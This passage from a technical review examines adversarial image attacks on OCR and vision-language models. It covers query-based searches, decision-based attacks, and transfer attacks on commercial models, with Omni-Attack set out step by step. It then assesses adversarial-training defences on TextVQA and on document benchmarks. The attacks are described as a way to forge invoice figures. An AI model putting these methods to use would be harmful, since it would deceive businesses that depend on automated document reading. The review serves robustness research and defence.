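Suppose h is 2/255, and adding a pattern gives a transcript with ρ = 0.990, while subtracting it gives 0.994. The difference of −0.004, divided by 2h, is about −0.255, which is the pattern's weight in the estimate before averaging. The attacker moves against the estimate, so this pattern pushes the image towards the version with the pattern added, which did more damage.

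Each round uses eight calls for probes and one to check the updated image. With 20 rounds and one initial call on the clean image, the search makes at most 1 + 20 × 9 = 181 calls per page. A call that returns nothing still counts, and the search assigns it the worst possible loss.

Estimating the gradient one colour value at a time takes two calls per value. A 1024×1024-pixel page has about 3.1 million colour values, so a single update would take more than 6 million calls. Random patterns change every value at once, so the number of calls per update doesn't depend on the size of the page.

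Using few patterns makes the gradient estimate less accurate. For a smooth loss, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/d), where q is the number of patterns and d the number of pixel values. With 4 patterns and 3.1 million values, it is about 0.001, so the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the best one. With the same number of patterns, an update on a larger page takes no more queries but is less useful.

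The settings add to the problem. At the learning rate of 0.03 that Sun and colleagues chose, Adam's first update moves nearly every pixel value by 0.03 of the full range, or 7.65/255, apart from white pixels that can't get any brighter. The main budget is 8/255, so the first step, based on four random patterns, takes most pixel values almost to the limit.

Sun and colleagues suggest that searching over fewer dimensions could improve the attack. An attacker who cares only about the total on an invoice could alter just the strip of the page around it. A strip of 400×40 pixels has 48,000 colour values, which raises the expected cosine eightfold, to about 0.009. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach for image captioning, where the output is also free text. The attack first selects the most promising pixels and then searches only over their colours, without gradients.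 It outperformed earlier attacks on captioning models, but a caption is one sentence, far shorter than a page.

### What the pilot found

The pilot pages came from OmniDocBench, a collection of annotated documents. The untargeted attack at 8/255 ran to completion on nine English pages and did not reach the threshold of ρ ≤ 0.05 on any of them. For the targeted attack, Sun and colleagues used Chinese pages, because changing one or two Chinese characters can change the meaning of a whole field. No targeted rewriting succeeded, and the available runs on those pages did not change the returned text.

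The most severe failures came from DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, which Sun and colleagues left out of the count. On the page where the transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, the model repeated a sentence about children in a classroom with more and more punctuation, then printed pieces of its instruction and garbled layout markers. The final ρ of 0.0571 corresponds to about 1,005 matching characters, or 13% of the clean transcript. Much of the drop came from length alone. If the model had transcribed the entire page correctly before it began to loop, the extra text would still have lowered ρ to 0.44.

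On another demonstration page, the attacker's chosen phrase never appeared, but the transcript shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters. Making the model lose track of its position on a page seems much easier than making it output specific text.

The demonstration pages show that small changes to an image can derail the decoder. The pilot had not yet compared those changes with random noise of the same size, so the pages don't show that the search found them by following its loss.

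### Why transcripts give so little guidance

If a model gets one character wrong on a page of 4,000, ρ = 2 × 3,999 / 8,000 = 0.99975, so one error moves the loss by 0.00025. To bring ρ from 1 down to 0.05 in 20 updates, the search has to corrupt about 190 more characters per update, assuming the transcript keeps its length.

Small differences in ρ would be less of a problem if they were reliable, since Adam turns even a tiny one into a full-sized step. But a misread comma changes ρ exactly as much as a misread digit in the total, so when two probes differ by a character or two, the attacker can't tell whether one is close to a serious failure or has just disturbed some punctuation.

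Rounding to whole pixel values often removes the difference between the two probes. Sun and colleagues planned to choose h from 0.0001/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. At the smallest setting, every value on a freshly scanned page rounds back to its original value, so the model receives the same image twice. At 1/255, about 38% of the values still round back.

JPEG compression removes more, because it also rounds the numbers that describe each 8×8 block of pixels. At quality 95, the usual tables round the numbers for the finest detail to multiples of about 10, whereas a probe with h = 1/255 typically changes them by about 1. On blank paper, nearly all of the probe's fine detail disappears. If all eight transcripts in the first round are identical, the estimate is zero and the image doesn't change.

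A larger h is less affected by rounding, but the attacker then estimates the average slope over a wider region, which may differ from the slope at the current image. At h = 4/255, a probe also pushes about 5% of the values past a budget of 8/255, even when it starts from the clean page. Once the image has moved to the edge of the budget, clipping affects many more values, and the two probes are no longer symmetric about the current image. A service that adds random noise would make the two results even harder to compare.

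Targeted attacks are harder still because the loss starts so close to zero. If the desired transcript differs from the clean one by a single digit in 4,000 characters, the loss starts at 0.00025, and the success rule requires it to fall to 5% of that. Only an exact match with the desired transcript meets this rule, since even one extra space leaves a loss of 0.000125. Until the right digit changes, almost any other change in the transcript raises the loss.

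An attacker could instead score only the line that contains the total. On the 25-character line from the example invoice, one wrong character moves ρ by 0.04, and errors elsewhere on the page no longer affect it. Unlike the token-level loss in a white-box attack, though, this loss would still be flat until the digit changed.

### Treating the transcript as a label

Salaun and colleagues applied attacks designed for image classifiers to OCR, treating the transcript as a label that either changes or stays the same, so they needed no similarity score. In their coursework setting, the instructor altered the page to attack the student's OCR software. They tested GOT-OCR2, Tesseract and EasyOCR, another open-source OCR program.

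Two of the three methods tested, RayS and ADBA, produced usable images. The third, SurFree, couldn't stay within its limit on total change. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and measures how strong the change must be before the output differs. It then reverses the direction of whole blocks of pixels, then smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that lets a weaker change succeed. ADBA tries two patterns at the same strength and keeps the one that still changes the output, so it avoids the calls RayS needs to measure exact strengths.

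These methods give the attacker a boundary to follow, but crossing it may change the text very little. Under RayS's formula, any output that differs from the original counts as a change, so one altered comma could be enough, and RayS stops once it finds such a change within the budget. ADBA continues, which may partly explain why it did more damage. Salaun and colleagues attribute the difference to ADBA's more focused search.

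They attacked selected lines on nine university assignments and then ran the OCR systems on those lines alone, cropped from the page. The table gives the character error rate (CER) on the cropped lines after the ADBA attack:

| Budget | GOT-OCR2 | EasyOCR | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 19.79% | 4.36% | 4.65% |
| 16/255 | 19.77% | 4.34% | 4.40% |
| 32/255 | 21.42% | 6.31% | 6.71% |
| 64/255 | 57.93% | 49.83% | 48.55% |

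The table has no row for clean images because Salaun and colleagues don't give the CER on the same cropped lines before the attack. GOT-OCR2's error rate of 19.79% at 8/255 therefore can't be attributed to the attack. The researchers suspect that the model, which was designed for full pages, reads isolated lines badly with or without an attack. The figures fit this explanation, since the error rate hardly changes between 8/255 and 32/255. If GOT-OCR2 misreads about 20% of the characters on clean crops, the attack added about 38 percentage points at 64/255 and almost nothing at 8/255.

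When GOT-OCR2 read the whole page, including the altered lines, its CER stayed below 3% at every budget. The model may have used the surrounding text to work out the damaged words, as Salaun and colleagues propose. Averaging the errors over the whole page could explain the result equally well. If the attacked lines made up 3% of the text, an error rate of 58% on them would add only 1.7 percentage points to the page's CER, close to the 1.69% measured after ADBA at 64/255.

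The whole-page figures have a baseline problem too. GOT-OCR2 has a CER of 0.00% on the assignments after ADBA at 8/255, but elsewhere in the study its CER on clean versions is 30.70%. The attack is very unlikely to have corrected those errors, so the two figures probably come from different page images or reference texts, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

The attacks also often needed thousands of calls, compared with at most 181 in the search by Sun and colleagues. The only perturbation budget that caused clear harm, 64/255, is a quarter of the full pixel range and eight times the main budget in that search. Ordinary stripes across the page were a better choice for an instructor, because they raised CER by an average of 35.9 points across the three systems and took almost no computing time.

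### Attacking a copy or a relative of the model

In a transfer attack, the attacker guesses which open model a service runs and prepares the image on a copy, so they don't need the weak signal from the returned text. The service receives only one unremarkable submission, so limits on the number of calls don't help.

If the attacker guesses exactly which model the service uses, returning only text gives little protection beyond any differences in preprocessing. A service could reveal its model by returning text like the runaway transcript from DeepSeek-OCR, which contained parts of the model's instruction and its layout markers.

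An attack built on a model that only resembles the target can also work. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that vision encoders are standardised and that many vision-language models share them. An image that distorts one encoder's features may therefore distort those of another model with the same or a similar encoder.

Han and colleagues measured this with their optimised watermarks. They prepared the images on one model and tested them unchanged on another, using 200 document pages with 894 questions. The attack success rate (ASR) again excludes questions that the tested model got wrong on the clean page.

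| Attack prepared on | Tested on | ASR, plain watermark | ASR, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL-2B | 12.06% | 50.07% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 24.17% | 66.28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen-3B | 6.06% | 17.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.46% | 12.29% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.20% | 11.35% |

A plain watermark already causes some wrong answers, so the effect of the attack is the difference between the last two columns. Between the InternVL models it is 38 points, even though the weights of their vision encoders differ. Between the LLaVA models, which combine the same type of encoder with different language models, it is 42 points. Between the Qwen models it is only 11 points, so a shared brand name does not guarantee a large effect. Between Qwen and InternVL it is 3 points in one direction and 6 in the other.

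Sun and colleagues expect attacks to transfer unreliably to a model as specialised as DeepSeek-OCR, and note that training a substitute for it would take a large set of labelled pages. The weak transfer between Qwen and InternVL supports the first point, but an attacker can avoid training a substitute by using a related open model. The later model described in *Unlimited OCR Works* uses the same encoder as DeepSeek-OCR, so an attack on either model's vision tokens might well affect the other. There appears to be no published test of that pair.

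*Omni-Attack* (2026) provides results for commercial models that answer questions about text in images, such as "What is the date of the receipt?" The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A language model invents a plausible wrong answer.
2. A text detector draws a box around each piece of text in the image.
3. The attacker removes one box at a time and asks a multimodal model the question again. If the model can no longer answer, that box contains the relevant text.
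4. The attacker enlarges the relevant box by half the length of its shorter side and allows changes only inside it.
5. For 1,000 steps, the attacker optimises those pixels against several open vision encoders at once. Random cropping, resizing and JPEG compression during the optimisation make the result less dependent on any single encoder or file format.

At a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of the questions with GPT-4o and 19.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Checking and correcting the boxes by hand raised the rates only to 41.0% and 20.3%. When the attacker could change the whole image instead, the rates fell to 1.5% and 0%. *Omni-Attack* suggests that this is because optimising over a large area may alter other information in the image instead of the text in question.

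Transfer attacks can still work on newer models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three open encoders to prepare images that made ten commercial models describe a scene of the attacker's choice, with an average success rate of 77.1%. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. These encoders learn to capture an image's general meaning, which is enough to make a model describe a market scene, but a false invoice total has to be right to the digit. The much lower rates in *Omni-Attack* may partly reflect this difference, although the two studies used different models and methods.

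### The size of the interface gap

The watermark study gives a rough estimate, for one model, of how much less often an attack succeeds without white-box access. On the same 200 pages and with the same kind of watermark, the white-box attack on InternVL2.5-8B succeeded 71.99% of the time and the attack transferred from Qwen succeeded 12.29% of the time, a difference of about 60 percentage points. The difference for Qwen2.5-VL is about 85 points, but its white-box figure comes from the full validation set of 1,285 pages.

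These estimates apply to question answering under a visible watermark, and to an attacker who has only one unrelated model. An attacker might narrow the gap by optimising an image against several models at once, as in *Omni-Attack*, by starting from a transferred image and improving it with queries, or by submitting several candidates through an ordinary account and using whichever one works.

The gap between white-box and string-only attacks is unknown for DeepSeek-OCR and GOT-OCR2 because white-box results are missing and the string-only results are incomplete. The string-only result on DeepSeek-OCR is a count of pages that crossed a threshold, which doesn't show how much accuracy the other pages lost. The results on GOT-OCR2 have no clean baseline.

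The nine failed searches don't show that DeepSeek-OCR is robust at 8/255. With so few pages, this search could still have a true success rate of one in four, and a better search might succeed far more often. The GPT-4o results show how much the choice of search can matter. An attacker who can change the whole image can also make any change inside the text box, so the worst case for the whole image must be at least as bad. Yet the whole-image attack succeeded 1.5% of the time and the local one 38.5%. A tester who had run only the whole-image attack would have concluded that GPT-4o was almost immune.

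A better method can also raise the success rate when the attacker's resources stay fixed. Nie and colleagues tested an earlier method for comparison, with the same three encoders and the same ten commercial models. Its average success rate was 36.2%, less than half that of their own method. The models were equally fragile in both tests, so the difference came from the method.

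## Training the model on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model's weights so that fewer images can fool it, however an attacker searches for them. Nobody appears to have published a page-transcription model trained this way to resist attackers. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which LLaVA answers questions about text in photographs, such as the brand on a bottle or the number on a bus.

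### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on clean pages. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each page:

min over θ of the average over pages (x, y) of [ max L(θ; x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct transcript and L is the same token-level loss that white-box attackers use. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with this objective. Applied to invoices, one training step would go as follows:

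1. Take a batch of scans with their correct transcripts.
2. Attack each scan, using the model's current weights. Malik and colleagues use three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255, which raise the loss on the correct text.
3. Run the model on the attacked scans and compute the loss against the correct transcripts.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, and throw the attacked scans away.

Suppose the model gives the "7" at the start of the total a probability of 0.98 on the clean scan, which is a loss of 0.02. The attack lowers the probability to 0.05, a loss of 3.0. The update might then raise it to 0.06 on the same attacked scan, a loss of 2.8. By the time this invoice comes up again, the weights have changed, so the attack has to find a new perturbation. With a fixed collection of attacked scans, the model could learn to read those scans but remain vulnerable to other perturbations.

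Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so an update with three steps takes roughly four times as much computation as one without any. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual extra computation at five to ten times that of the original training. More PGD steps don't always help. In a test on questions about photographs, Malik and colleagues measured 27.3% accuracy under attack after training with one step, 30.2% with three and 29.8% with five.

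### Robust vision encoders

LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen while they trained the rest of the model, so anyone who makes a robust copy of the encoder can swap it in without retraining the language model. Early work on this defence took that approach.

Schlarmann and colleagues describe TeCoA, from 2023, as the only earlier method for making CLIP's vision encoder robust. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with category labels. CLIP's text encoder turns each category name into a vector tₖ, and the loss measures how well the attacked photograph matches its correct category c:

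L = −log [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), t_c)) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)) ]

The inner attack moves the photograph's features f(x + δ) away from the right category, and training moves them back. This loss does not reward the encoder for keeping details that aren't needed to tell the categories apart, such as the lettering on a shop sign.

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the categories with the original encoder's own output. Their method, FARE, uses the squared distance between the attacked image's features and the features f₀(x) that the original encoder gave to the clean image:

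L = ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, avoiding the text encoder reduces the overfitting seen in TeCoA. Sim-CLIP, a later method, also keeps the robust features close to CLIP's original ones. FARE would have a practical advantage for OCR because it needs no labels. A company could run it on an archive of untranscribed scans, though no published study seems to have tried this.

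Malik and colleagues argue that keeping a new encoder's features close to the original's limits how robust it can become. The alternative, which takes more compute, is to pretrain the encoder on attacked images from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this with about a billion captioned images from the web. During training, an attack alters each image to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match it to the right one. Training began with 112×112-pixel images and two attack steps, and finished with 336×336-pixel images, four steps and a budget of 8/255. It processed about 5.8 billion samples, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

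### Reading text under a strong attack

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with each of eight vision encoders on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They used the staged white-box attack APGD-Ensemble at a budget of 8/255. This attack reduces accuracy with the ordinary CLIP encoder from 42.86% to zero, so the share of lost accuracy that another encoder restores is its accuracy under attack divided by 42.86%.

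| Vision encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (undefended) | 42.86% | 0% | n/a |
| FARE | 31.0% | 5.66% | 0.13 |
| Sim-CLIP | 24.86% | 4.74% | 0.11 |
| ViT-B/16 (adversarial training on ImageNet only) | 9.80% | 1.20% | 0.03 |
| AdvXL-H | 20.96% | 8.12% | 0.19 |
| AdvXL-G | 22.64% | 9.42% | 0.22 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 38.98% | 16.44% | 0.38 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 42.26% | 17.76% | 0.41 |

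The two AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained on attacked web images and their captions. The AdvXL encoders had similar pretraining, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet. All the defended encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of the attack.

FARE restores about 13% of the lost accuracy and AdvXLCLIP-H about 41%. Each test used 500 images, so AdvXLCLIP-H's accuracy under attack has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Its lead over FARE is far larger than that, but its lead over the smaller AdvXLCLIP-L isn't. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder it replaces, so the benefit doesn't depend on a larger network.

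The best encoder in this test, AdvXLCLIP-H, also loses only 0.6 points on clean images, while FARE loses nearly 12. But a restored share of 0.41 still leaves LLaVA wrong on more than four out of five questions, which is too inaccurate for a company that pays invoices automatically.

Before training the full model, Malik and colleagues used a low-compute test to predict which encoders would work. They fitted a single linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's and checked how well the result recognised objects under attack. The encoders pretrained on images with captions did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did poorly. ViT-B/16, one of the ImageNet-only encoders, later scored just 9.8% on clean TextVQA images.

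### Training the whole model

A developer could also apply the objective to the language model. LLaVA's training has two stages. The first trains a small projection layer to convert the encoder's output into vision tokens, and the second trains that layer and the language model to follow instructions about images. By default, Malik and colleagues added attacks only to the second stage and left the vision encoder frozen.

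Training on attacked images made the model worse when it used the ordinary CLIP encoder. Its average accuracy on clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5% across four sets of questions, including TextVQA, and the APGD-Ensemble attack still reduced it to zero. Its average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported "a completely crashed model" after a similar experiment with ordinary CLIP.

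Malik and colleagues explain that training on fragile visual features can disrupt the link between images and language instead of strengthening it. This probably happens because a small perturbation changes a fragile encoder's output so much that the vision tokens no longer describe the image, while the training target is still the correct answer. The language model can then lower its loss only by relying less on the image and more on the question and on common answers, which also makes it perform worse on clean images. In OCR, the same shift would produce plausible text that isn't on the page.

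The same training helped when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L, whose features change much less under attack. Average accuracy under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Relative to the undefended model's 54.5%, the restored share rose from 0.48 to 0.55. The gain was smaller under a single APGD attack, from 32.5% to 34.0%. Most of the robustness therefore came from the encoder, and training the language model added a modest amount.

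Adding attacks to the first stage too raised accuracy under attack only to 30.7% and required more computation. The two studies got different results when they kept training the encoder. When Malik and colleagues updated it during the second stage, the caption score under APGD-Ensemble fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated theirs at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the other parts, and robustness improved. Small updates may preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

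Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried to make their models write an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell stocks. They used six target texts with ten photographs each and 5,000 attack iterations. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and never on any robust version. At 16/255, it succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the model adversarially trained in both its encoder and its instruction stage. TeCoA's result makes it look more robust than it is, because a model that writes something unrelated to the image also counts as having resisted the attack.

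At 16/255, the adversarial images made against the robust models seemed to contain partial drawings of the target text. This would help in OCR, because a person might notice a "1" drawn over the "7". But the low success rates may not carry over to a false total that differs from the true one by a single digit, because that is a much smaller change than making a model describe a photograph with a sentence about stocks.

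### Other training methods on TextVQA

Two studies from July 2026 tried to improve on FARE while still training only the encoder. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CARE, which trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's. CARE adds terms that keep the two encoders' outputs on clean images similar, and continually averages their weights into a third encoder, which the developer uses.

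Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, introduced DAFT, which combines FARE's distance with a loss based on full captions:

L = max(0, cos(f(x + δ), t₋) − cos(f(x + δ), t₊) + 0.2) + 0.5 · ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

Here t₊ is the vector for the image's own caption, and t₋ is the vector for the other caption in the batch most similar to the attacked image. The first term becomes zero once the attacked image is more similar to its own caption than to the other one by at least 0.2. Each training step first raises this loss with ten PGD steps to make the attacked image, then lowers it by changing the encoder's weights.

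The table compares these methods on TextVQA under attacks at 4/255, which reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0.0% in all three studies. The restored share is again the defended model's accuracy under attack divided by the undefended model's clean accuracy.

| Study | Training method | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, under attack | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
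| Wang, Xie and colleagues | TeCoA | 37.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 0.28 |
| | FARE | 37.0% | 26.2% | 10.2% | 0.28 |
| | Pretraining on attacked images | 37.0% | 42.7% | 29.8% | 0.81 |
| | The same, plus instruction tuning at 8/255 | 37.0% | 38.2% | 32.4% | 0.88 |
| Nguyen, Dong and colleagues | FARE | 37.1% | 27.6% | 10.9% | 0.29 |
| | CARE | 37.1% | 23.7% | 11.1% | 0.30 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | FARE | 45.3% | 26.4% | 9.4% | 0.21 |
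| | DAFT | 45.3% | 25.2% | 8.7% | 0.19 |

The studies used related but not identical attacks, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. Wang, Xie and colleagues used Schlarmann and colleagues' staged procedure on 500 images, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a two-stage version of it on 1,000. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues ran APGD, including targeted attacks, for 100 iterations on 500 images.

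CARE and DAFT do better than FARE on general questions but not on reading, so their average scores are a poor guide to how well they read. Averaged over all its question sets, CARE scores 23.0% under attack at 4/255, and FARE scores 20.7%. On TextVQA, CARE's lead is only 0.2 points, well within sampling error, and its clean accuracy is about four points lower than FARE's. DAFT leads FARE by 24.5% to 23.6% on average but is slightly behind on TextVQA.

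The figures of 0.81 and 0.88 overstate the benefit of pretraining on attacked images. The undefended model in that comparison had a smaller encoder and took images of 224×224 pixels, while the pretrained encoder took 336×336. Ordinary CLIP scored 46.1% at the higher resolution in a separate test of clean accuracy. Using that score as the baseline, and assuming the attack again reduces accuracy to zero, the restored share at 4/255 would be about 0.70 instead of 0.88.

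At 8/255, the accuracy of the model with both stages of training falls from 32.4% to 22.5%, and its restored share, adjusted the same way, is about 0.49. The version with only a pretrained encoder scores 17.7%, almost exactly what Malik and colleagues measured for AdvXLCLIP-H. The best methods therefore have a restored share of about 0.4 to 0.5 at Sun and colleagues' main budget.

### Why reading text may lose more than captioning

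Fine-tuning on attacked images harms reading more than other tasks. In Malik and colleagues' tests on clean images, LLaVA with FARE keeps 90% of its caption score on COCO photographs and 89% of its accuracy on general questions, but only 72% on TextVQA. With Sim-CLIP, it keeps 88% of its caption score and 58% of its TextVQA accuracy. Under the APGD-Ensemble attack, FARE restores about a quarter of the accuracy lost on general questions, which is about twice the share it restores on TextVQA.

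The choice of training images is one likely reason. AdvXLCLIP-H and AdvXL-H differ mainly in that AdvXL-H had further adversarial training on ImageNet. AdvXL-H's caption score is 13% lower, and its TextVQA accuracy is 20.96%, compared with 42.26% for AdvXLCLIP-H. ImageNet's labels name objects and animals, so an encoder can fit them well without reading any text.

Replacing ImageNet with another set of photographs doesn't seem to help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained FARE on COCO, whose pictures are more complex, and its clean TextVQA accuracy was 26.4%. In the other two studies in the table, which used ImageNet, it was 26.2% and 27.6%. The web images that Wang, Xie and colleagues used are far more varied, which may be why their encoder kept its ability to read text.

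The size of the relevant details probably matters too. An attack within a small budget works through faint patterns spread over many pixels, so training makes the encoder less sensitive to such patterns. It may then also miss thin strokes, such as the bar that distinguishes an "e" from a "c". A caption can still be correct, because a bus is recognisable even when its number is unreadable.

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AdPO* that TeCoA and FARE lose fine detail. Wang, Xie and colleagues' results on clean images fit that view. FARE slightly improves CLIP's accuracy on broad object categories, from 83.3% to 84.7%, but CLIP's accuracy at distinguishing car models falls from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.8% with TeCoA.

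AdPO is meant to avoid the loss by generating text during training. A small vision-language model describes each clean image and its attacked version, and training favours the description of the clean image. Only the encoder's weights change. Liu and colleagues report better results for AdPO than for FARE, but Malik and colleagues found that both were similarly weak under APGD-Ensemble.

Low resolution makes thin strokes harder to preserve. If LLaVA shrinks an A4 page to 336 pixels high, the capital letters in 10-point type are about three pixels tall. They are eight or nine pixels tall in DeepSeek-OCR's whole-page view, which is 1,024 pixels high, and can be larger in its tiles. A robust encoder designed for OCR might therefore lose less clean accuracy than FARE does on TextVQA. Developers would have to train one, because the robust encoders in these studies take small images and don't fit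 DeepSeek-OCR's two-network design.

### The clean-accuracy cost against a string-only attacker

None of these TextVQA studies tested an attacker who sees only the returned text. If APGD-Ensemble comes close to the worst case, accuracy against this attacker would be at least the white-box figure, which is about 18% for AdvXLCLIP-H at 8/255.

The loss on clean images could still make the defence a bad bargain. Suppose a string-only attack lowers the undefended model's TextVQA accuracy from 42.9% to 38%, an invented figure. LLaVA with FARE answers only 31.0% of the questions correctly with no attack at all, so its restored share could be no better than:

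(31.0 − 38) / (42.9 − 38) = −1.4

The defence would do more harm than the attack. AdvXLCLIP-H starts from 42.3% and could restore up to 0.88. If string-only attacks are as weak as they appeared in Sun and colleagues' pilot, a service that keeps its weights secret should judge a robust encoder first by its clean accuracy. If an attacker is likely to have the weights or a closely related model, the robustness justifies a larger loss of clean accuracy.

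### Adversarial training for documents

Song and Shmatikov doubted that adversarial training would suit OCR because OCR can output any string of characters, which makes it hard to assemble a comprehensive set of attacked examples. With Tesseract's set of 111 characters, a 25-character line has more than 10⁵¹ possible readings.

The training objective doesn't require a list of possible wrong readings. The inner attack changes the image to make the correct transcript less probable, and following the gradient leads to whichever wrong text is easiest to reach. In a generative model, the loss at each position already compares the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary.

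A weaker form of the objection remains. Untargeted attacks may keep finding the same easy failures, such as runaway repetition, and rarely produce an otherwise correct page with one wrong digit. A model trained on them could learn to avoid gibberish and still misread a total. Developers could add targeted attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong digit, but there seems to be no published test of this.

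Song and Shmatikov also point out that two almost identical images can have different correct readings. Most researchers working on photographs assume that a small change leaves the right answer unchanged. That assumption holds for dark ink at 8/255, because ink and paper differ by around 200 grey levels. But an attacker can erase any mark that differs from its background by 16 levels or less. For example, a pale decimal point at grey level 240 on white paper can rise to 248 while the paper falls to 247. Training would then require the model to write a decimal point that is no longer visible, which rewards guessing. Leaving such faint marks out of the inner attack would avoid the problem.

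The closest published results on document pages are for classification rather than OCR. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023) trained two networks to sort pages into 16 types, such as emails and advertisements. They generated a new attack on every page in each pass through the training set. The attack on the test pages used 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

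| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 90.8% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 87.7% | 0.97 |
| ResNet50 | 89.0% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 84.3% | 0.95 |

These shares are far higher than any on TextVQA. The task is easier, since a page's layout often reveals its type, and the input pages were only 240×240 pixels, too small for ordinary print to be legible. The main test attack was also the same kind used in training, so a stronger one such as APGD might do more damage.

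Fronteau and colleagues also tested attackers with less access. One estimated gradients from the network's output scores instead of using its weights. This attack reduced EfficientNetB0's accuracy to 2.5% without the defence but only to 88.0% with it, which suggests the training did more than make the gradients useless. Another attacker used images prepared on a robust ResNet50. These lowered the undefended EfficientNetB0's accuracy only to about 84%, and the defended one scored 88.9%, a restored share of roughly 0.7. Neither attacker was limited to a transcript, as a user of an OCR service would be.

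*BusiNet* (2022) trains a network to find text in business documents, using PGD examples as difficult training images. The aim was to help the network cope with unfamiliar noise in scans, rather than to defend it against attackers. The work shows that adversarial training can fit into a document pipeline, but it does not show how well the detector would withstand an attack.

Robustness to one kind of change may also not extend to another. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes character recognisers trained on attacked images and tested on puzzles with false foreground patterns and shifted colour channels. ResNet50 recognised 96.18% of its training images but only 3.96% of the puzzles. Ordinary differences between the training and test images may account for part of this gap. Even so, a parser trained against faint noise could remain vulnerable to the visible marks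 that make layout-based parsers skip lines.

These results don't cover page transcription. Pintore and colleagues, whose white-box attacks forged answers on invoices, list adversarial training adapted to documents as future work. To measure how much it helps generative OCR, someone would have to train a parser on attacked pages and compare it with the original model under the same attacks, using character error rate and how often each model reads totals exactly.

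### ArmorOCR

*ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on text that people can read but machines often can't. The training used two sets of generated images.

The first stage uses 50,000 examples and a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives the correct text and a version of the image that has been changed to make the text easier to read, for example by resizing, rotating or flipping it. The student, which is the model being trained, receives only the original image and generates an answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The second stage uses 70,000 examples and reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding text, transcribing it and answering questions about it.

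Cao and colleagues built AdvSpot, a test with 383 images of 13 types, including mirrored text, letters made of dots and words blended into AI-generated scenes. Training raised their model's accuracy on the test from 29.8% to 57.1%, compared with 45.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the larger models they tested. Its scores on three general OCR benchmarks stayed about the same, so the training did not obviously make it worse at reading ordinary text.

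The gains were uneven. Accuracy on words blended into AI-generated scenes rose from 5.7% to 82.9%, but accuracy on low-contrast text fell from 45.7% to 42.9%, which could be a difference of a single image. On a separate benchmark, AdvOCR, the model improved from 12% to 68% on synthetic images and from 30% to 44% on real ones. The gain may have been larger on synthetic images because the model was also trained on synthetic images.

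The training method mattered more than the images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 50,000 first-stage examples raised AdvSpot accuracy only to 32.9%, while the teacher method raised it to 46.8%. A similar method could help in adversarial training for OCR, where the student reads the attacked page and the teacher reads the clean one.

ArmorOCR does not test resistance to bounded perturbations. Its changes are large and visible, with no per-pixel limit ε, and many of the images have no clean version, so a restored share can't be calculated for them. Cao and colleagues also fixed the test images in advance rather than optimising them against the finished model's weights or returned text. A model could learn to read mirrored words and dot patterns and still fail completely under a PGD attack at 8/255.

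## Altering the image before it is read

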